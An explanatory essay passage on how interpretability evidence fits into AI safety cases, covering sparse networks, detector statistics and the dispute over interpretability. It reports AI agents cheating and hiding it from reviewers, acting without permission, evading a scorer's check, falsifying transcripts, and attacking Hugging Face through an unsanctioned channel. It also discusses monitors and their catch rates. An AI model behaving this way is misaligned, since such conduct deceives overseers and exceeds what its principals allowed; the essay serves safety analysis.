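For each image *x* with label *y*, the procedure searches for a small change δ that makes the network do as badly as possible, then adjusts the weights to do better on the changed image.

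In 2019, Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that image networks trained this way have features that people can recognise much more easily. When they adjusted an image to activate one unit strongly, the result often showed an identifiable pattern or part of an object, whereas with ordinary networks it tended to look like noise. They could also make an unrelated image resemble a photograph by adjusting it until its late-layer activations matched the photograph's. The experiments with model metamers showed a similar but incomplete improvement.

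Adversarial training makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. In 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues reported that a large network for CIFAR-10 classified 95.2% of ordinary test images correctly after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The features may look better partly for the same reason that accuracy falls. If ordinary networks rely partly on fragile patterns that people don't notice, as the experiment with relabelled images suggests, adversarial training discourages the network from using those patterns. An auditor who studies the adversarially trained network would then learn little about the fragile patterns that an ordinary network still uses.

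### Networks with few connections

Removing most of a language model's connections can make it simpler. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks when every activation outside the circuit was replaced with its average. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well.

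One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in an early layer detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

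Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text, so a higher average indicates deeper nesting. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because extra tokens lower the average. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 50 tokens give only 0.04, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The full model did fail on long nested lists. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers had not used the failures to construct it.

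Sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think these models are unlikely to ever match the most capable ones.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a later replication, reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the models' true computations. This is possible because the pruning method rewards a circuit for being small and doing the task, but not for doing it the same way as the full model. Gao and colleagues did show that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely harms its performance, but they acknowledge that full confidence in the circuit's faithfulness would require a test such as causal scrubbing.

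In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights without first choosing a task. They removed a weight, found the text on which this changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied repaired at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%. A rule that applied to more than half of all positions did not count.

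| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense version of the story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they have the same design. It supports the claim that sparse weights are easier to explain, though about 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse version still lack a reliable rule of this kind. Without the test on new text, about one in eight of Pythia's weights would seem to have an explanation.

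Other researchers make different parts of the network sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many MLP neurons can be active at once and reports a label score of 0.866 for the neurons. Like the label scores of SAEs, this score needs to be compared with that of an untrained network.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continue training an existing model instead of training a new one. They remove links between word positions as long as the model's prediction error stays below a set limit. In OLMo-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44% of the links remained, and the prediction error rose only from 2.25 to 2.29. Across the models they studied, the circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections.

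### Whether the findings carry over to ordinary networks

Two networks can give the same answers by different methods, so a circuit in a sparse network is at most a hypothesis about a dense one. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that the hypothesis is useful. Long nested lists caused errors in both sparse models and dense models of similar ability, and the two kinds of model did poorly at predicting mostly the same words. The shared errors on lists suggest that the models may use similar methods, but a dense model might miscount brackets in a long list for some other reason.

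A more direct test uses what Gao and colleagues call bridges. They train a sparse model alongside a dense one, together with maps that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. They then change a meaningful node in the sparse model and translate the change to the dense model. When they switched the node for quotation mark type from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

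A bridge experiment is a form of steering, so the translated change may work through a pathway that the dense model doesn't ordinarily use. Training the bridge also rewards the sparse model for producing activations that work when translated into the dense model. This builds in some agreement between the two models, so researchers should test that agreement on tasks and text not used in training.

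Training an existing model to be sparse doesn't guarantee that its original circuits survive. Draye and colleagues kept the prediction error nearly constant, but a model can reach the same error with different circuits. The extra training may have removed redundant pathways and left the main one, or it may have moved the computation elsewhere. To find out, researchers could take a circuit from the sparse model, predict the effect of patching each of its steps in the original model, run those patches, and compare the results with those for random circuits of the same size.

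## What interpretive evidence can support in a safety argument

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an argument that leads from true statements about the model's circuits to the conclusion that the model is safe enough, not just the statements themselves. A safety case sets out such an argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents a safety case as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

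### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this coding assistant will not sabotage the company's software when employees use it in an isolated environment". The setting is part of the claim, so the same assistant would need a new case if it had internet access. Anthropic uses the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which also ties a safety case to a given application in a given environment.

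The argument connects the claim to the evidence. For the coding assistant, the argument might be that a monitor would detect any attempt at sabotage and has detected none, so the assistant has made no attempt. The evidence would include the monitor's records and tests of how often it catches sabotage. A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument even if the evidence is accurate. For example, if the testers tried only clumsy sabotage, the monitor's high detection rate doesn't show that it would detect a careful attempt.

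In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested models for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They then trained two models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other.

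These figures support the claim that covert actions became much rarer in the tests. A safety case would also need to show that they are rarer when the models are in use. OpenAI points out that the models may also have become better at recognising tests, which is a defeater for the step from tests to use. To answer that defeater, the developer needs an interpretive claim, such as "the model did not take this for a test". A probe for test recognition might support that claim, but the probe could be tracking formal wording instead. Interpretive evidence is often used in a safety case to answer one defeater, and it brings defeaters of its own.

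Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It asks instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A label on a feature or a diagram of a circuit doesn't provide that limit, so the developer has to work out how much the finding should change the estimated probability of harm.

### Finding a harmful mechanism and ruling one out

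One good demonstration can establish that a harmful mechanism exists. Suppose the coding assistant inserts a bug after reading a competitor's name, and researchers find a direction in the model that becomes active when it reads the name. The bugs stop when they remove this direction but not when they remove random ones, and the result holds on new prompts. The researchers can report a harmful mechanism without understanding the rest of the model.

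The finding can give the developer a reason to hold the assistant back even if the direction's label is wrong. For example, if the direction tracks all company names and not only competitors', the assistant still inserts bugs. The label matters more for the repair, since a developer who trusts it will look for other triggers only among competitors' names.

To show that no harmful mechanism exists, researchers have to rule out every mechanism that could cause the harm on any input the setting allows. He et al. needed over 100,000 interventions in larger models just to rule out pairs of attention heads on simple tasks. A mechanism for sabotage could involve any number of components, and nobody has a complete list of inputs that might trigger it. Finding a beneficial mechanism doesn't help much, because a direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests can exist alongside another mechanism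 that causes harm without any request.

Developers can use evidence of a problem more easily than evidence of its absence. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission. This behaviour was reason enough to withhold the model, even without an explanation of its circuits. If the tests had found nothing, the decision to release would have depended on how much they could have missed.

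### What a clean set of random tests leaves open

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of ordinary requests. The chance that *n* random requests reveal no failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A system that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all of 3,000 random trials. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 random trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

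If the true failure rate is one in a million, the tester has a 99.7% chance of seeing no failures. The tester would need about 3 million trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Yet a system that answers 10 million requests a day would fail about ten times a day.

A directed search can find rare failures with far fewer tests than random sampling if it targets the right inputs. Suppose a model fails only on questions about pension accounting in Welsh. These make up 1 in 100,000 requests, and the model fails on a tenth of them, so its overall failure rate is one in a million. A tester who has a reason to try such questions needs only 29 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Interpretability tools can sometimes provide that reason. For example, SAE features in one model with a planted behavior led an investigator to ask it about AI policy.

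If a directed search finds no problems, the tester can't infer a failure rate from that result. For example, a thousand questions about tax law in Welsh wouldn't show how the network handles questions about pensions. The strength of the evidence depends on the share of real problems that such a search would have found.

### What a silent detector is worth

The same question arises for any tool that gives a verdict on a whole model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and the detector raises a false alarm on 1% of models without one. If the detector is silent, Bayes' rule gives

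odds of a problem = prior odds × (1 − catch rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate),

where the catch rate is the share of real problems that the detector finds. The prior odds are 1 to 9. With a catch rate of 95%, the new odds are (1/9) × (0.05/0.99), or about 0.0056, so the probability of a problem falls to about 0.6%. With a catch rate of 30%, it falls only to about 7%.

| Catch rate | Probability of a problem if the detector is silent | Probability of a problem if it raises an alarm |
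|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 30% | 7.3% | 77% |

An alarm from the weaker detector is still strong evidence, because healthy models rarely trigger one, but the absence of an alarm changes the probability little. The final probability also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the developer had started at 50%, no alarm from the weaker detector would have left a probability of 41%.

Catch rates for natural problems are hard to measure because researchers don't have a set of ordinary models whose hidden problems they already know. They can test detectors on planted behaviours instead, but the results depend heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Lie detectors that did well on familiar lies also did much worse on new types. A developer who thinks a detector's catch rate is equally likely to be 95% or 30% should put the probability of a hidden problem at about 4% when the detector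 finds nothing, roughly seven times the figure for a detector known to catch 95%.

A similar problem affects the more modest proposal of tracking whether deception rises or falls from one model to the next, without trying to find every case. Suppose an old model deceives users 10 times and a monitor catches 60% of the cases, while a new model deceives them 20 times over the same length of time and the monitor catches 30%. The monitor catches six cases for each model, so deception appears constant although it has doubled. Trends are informative only if the catch rate stays roughly the same, or if someone measures it again for each model.

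### Tools that share a weakness

Developers often combine several tools in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose five tools each catch 70% of problems and each raise a false alarm on 1% of healthy models. If the tools err independently, the chance that all five miss a given problem is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Starting from the same 10% estimate, if none of the five reports a problem, the probability that one exists falls to about 0.03%. But if all five miss the same problems and raise the same false alarms, the probability falls only to about 3.3%, the same as with one tool.

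Real tools probably fall between these cases. Suppose all five tools miss the same tenth of possible problems and catch the others independently, with each tool still catching 70% of problems overall. If none of the tools flags a problem, the probability that one exists is about 1.2%, 40 times higher than it would be with fully independent tools. Adding more tools with the same blind spot would never bring it below about 1%.

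Weaknesses shared by two pieces of evidence are easy to overlook. A probe and an SAE that read the same layer both miss anything the model computes elsewhere. If one language model labelled the examples for two lie detectors, both detectors may have learned its mistakes. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a behavioural test and an activation reading from the same session both describe the model only under test.

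Researchers can check whether two tools fail independently by comparing what they miss. If each tool misses 30 of 100 planted behaviours and the misses are independent, both should miss about 9 of the same behaviours. An overlap of 25 would show that the second tool adds little. This check covers only behaviours like the planted ones, so a developer should also prefer tools that would fail for different reasons. For example, a test of whether a model can escape its isolated environment doesn't depend on reading its activations correctly.

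### Internal evidence in an Anthropic system card

An Anthropic system card (a document that a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks) describes an agent that cheated on a task and then widened a confidence interval to make its answer look plausible, while reasoning about how a human reviewer would see it. *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, URIBurner's summary of a report by the evaluation organisation METR, cites the case and notes that the card also used interpretability. It counts deceptive behaviour in about 25 of 44 misalignment incidents, of which 5 involved actions that could fool users even on closer review.

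In a case like this, the action and the written reasoning already support the claim that the agent was hiding something. Activations can add support if a feature linked to concealment is active at the same moment. A useful control would be to measure the same feature when a model widens an interval for an honest reason, such as noisy data. If the feature is equally active in those cases, it adds nothing to the case for concealment. Even if it is less active, the evidence would support only a claim about this incident, not the broader claim that the model has deceptive aims.

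### How METR inferred the motives of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran many agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

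METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines, among other things, why the agents carried out the attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the program that scored the test, rather than to steal answers.

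The two motives would lead to different behaviour, so the conclusion rests on what the agents did as well as what they said. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the flags themselves, so they had little use for stolen ones. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. METR thinks that most of the board's activity before the attack consisted of efforts to get round this check, and that the attack grew out of those efforts.

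The belief was false, because OpenAI had not set up any such check. An agent that knew this could have just submitted its flag. The agents instead spent days on elaborate projects, which make sense only if they expected the check. The attributed belief therefore explains what the agents did as well as what they wrote, which is the kind of evidence dispositionalists ask for. METR could make this argument without locating the belief in the agents' activations.

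METR qualifies its conclusions for several reasons. The transcripts were so long that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. A small fraction of the activity was missing from the data, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents under study had falsified. The falsified entries METR found were small tests, but it can't rule out having missed others. Some counts also depended heavily on definitions. A strict classifier found that at least 20% of the agents under study were clearly interested in altering their transcripts, while looser criteria gave about 50%.

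The investigators also misread the term "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages. They thought it referred to a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. In a shorter investigation, a mistake like that could easily go uncorrected.

The agents' reasoning and messages agree about the motive, but they are not independent evidence because the same agents wrote both. METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and some of the agents that OpenAI launched ran on that model. This doesn't show that the analysis was biased, but a second analysis using another developer's model would have been a useful check.

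METR could not query the main model, so it could not run the most direct test of the motive. Someone who can query the model could give it the same task and tell it that nobody will check how it obtained the flag. If METR is right, most agents should then submit the flag and ignore the scorer.

### What OpenAI would require before training

Two months after the attack, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results. OpenAI would like the documentation to reach the standard of a safety case, but calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

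The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the safeguards proposed in the guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and repeatedly test whether models can escape their isolated environments. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and stop the training run if recognition passes a set threshold. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

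IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

Most of these requirements don't depend on an account of the model's inner workings. A tester can check an isolated environment by trying to get out of it, and can check whether a record is intact. But tracking whether the model recognizes tests relies on a claim about what the model believes. The threshold is only as good as the method for measuring recognition, so the documentation should include how often that method detects recognition when it is present, and the controls used to establish that rate.

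According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by November and was using several layers of protection so that no single safeguard had to be perfect. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training. This is a sensible response to weak interpretive evidence, since it is much easier to test whether a model can reach the internet than whether it would try to.

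OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations assess its work. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the plan. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research will test four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion, which here means working covertly against the developer's intentions.
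- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

The value of the third claim depends on the last, which is about the catch rate. If detection is poor, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence, like no alarm from the detector with a 30% catch rate.

Some researchers think the assessors have too little access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This matters for a safety case because outsiders can't raise a defeater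 if they never see the evidence for it.

### The dispute over interpretability's role

In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The usual argument for this hope is that a deceptive model can give whatever answers people want to hear, but faking its internal computations would be harder. If a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, more tests of that kind can't distinguish them, but examining their internal computations might.

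Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the studies of misleading patching directions and deception detectors, once accepted this argument but rejected part of it in 2025. He thought it required high reliability from behavioural tests but not from interpretability. Tools that read activations also make errors, and failing to find deception doesn't prove it absent. Without a breakthrough, he expected neither approach to provide highly reliable safeguards against systems far more capable than people. He still wanted interpretability as one of several safeguards, because its errors can differ from those of behavioural tests.

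One objection is that researchers might eventually understand 99.9% of a model and run only that part, discarding anything hidden in the rest. A commenter on Nanda's essay replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation yet accounts for more than about 20% to 50% of even the small part of a model it describes. Nanda worried that understanding that much of a model might be impractical, and that an unwanted behaviour could pass through the understood part, in the exact values of activations that researchers had described only roughly. The circuits and dictionaries described so far support these doubts, since many fit a model well on average but leave out parts that matter.

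Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott were more sceptical in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. A model's weights can take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could summarise its behaviour in a paragraph without losing the unusual cases where danger often lies. They also cite a study of one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, which took months and explained only part of the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), they add, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and Google DeepMind then made them a lower priority.

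The argument about compression is strong against the claim that a model contains no harmful mechanism, because that claim covers every unusual case. It is weaker against the claim that a particular harmful mechanism exists, because researchers can describe one mechanism briefly without explaining the rest of the model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. This approach may well be more practical, but its results need the same controls as any other steering result.

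In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to sceptics that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. He also lists cases in which analysis led to better models, such as work on attention that improved later designs. But he concedes that he has no success story in safety. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no circuit analysis helped to diagnose or fix the problem.

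Potts says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely on large teams that try to provoke bad behaviour. He would invest in interpretability for the longer term because he expects behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rise. So he and his opponents disagree less about today's tools than about future ones. None of them would now base a safety case on interpretability alone, and much of the dispute is about how much money and talent the research deserves.

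Events since then mostly fit the layered view. Anthropic has pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Amodei has proposed legislation on the pace of AI development. Both steps are compatible with his case for interpretability, but can go ahead before interpretability succeeds. OpenAI has brought in an interpretability company as one of its four assessors. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many and list false confidence from partial understanding among its risks.

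Nanda's ranking of the layers may need to change, however. In 2025 he thought reading a model's chain of thought was probably a better first choice than interpretability for early powerful systems. Evidence from chains of thought has weakened since, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. This increases the need for other evidence but doesn't make probes or SAEs more accurate.

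### Which evidence each claim needs

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, divide arguments for safety into four groups. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. A web guide also called *Safety Cases* adds a case based on understanding, in which researchers analyse the final model well enough to certify that all its outputs are safe. According to the guide, progress in interpretability could eventually make this possible. At present, proofs of that kind exist only for small networks and narrow properties.

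A safety argument from trustworthiness needs a great deal of interpretive evidence because it makes a claim about the model's aims, while an argument from control needs little, as long as the tests assume that the model will try to cause harm.

| Safety claim | Evidence it needs | What interpretive evidence can add now |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are rare in ordinary use | Random samples of real requests, large enough for the rate in the claim | Little |
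| The model cannot do the harmful task | Determined attempts to get the best performance out of it, including further training | Signs that it has knowledge it does not show |
| Safeguards would stop a model that tried to cause harm | Attacks on the safeguards by capable people and models | A further monitor, if someone has measured its catch rate and its overlap with the others |
| The model contains a particular harmful mechanism | Interventions that keep activations in their ordinary range, with controls and new prompts | The main evidence, and enough to justify holding the model back |
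| An agent acted from a particular motive | Intact records, and actions that rival motives would not predict | Support for one reading of the incident |
| The model does not aim to deceive | Records of what training rewarded, tests in unfamiliar settings, and detectors with a known catch rate on natural cases | A modest fall in the probability of a problem |
| No allowed input leads to a harmful output | A proof, or a check of every input | A shorter proof for small networks, but no guarantee for large ones |
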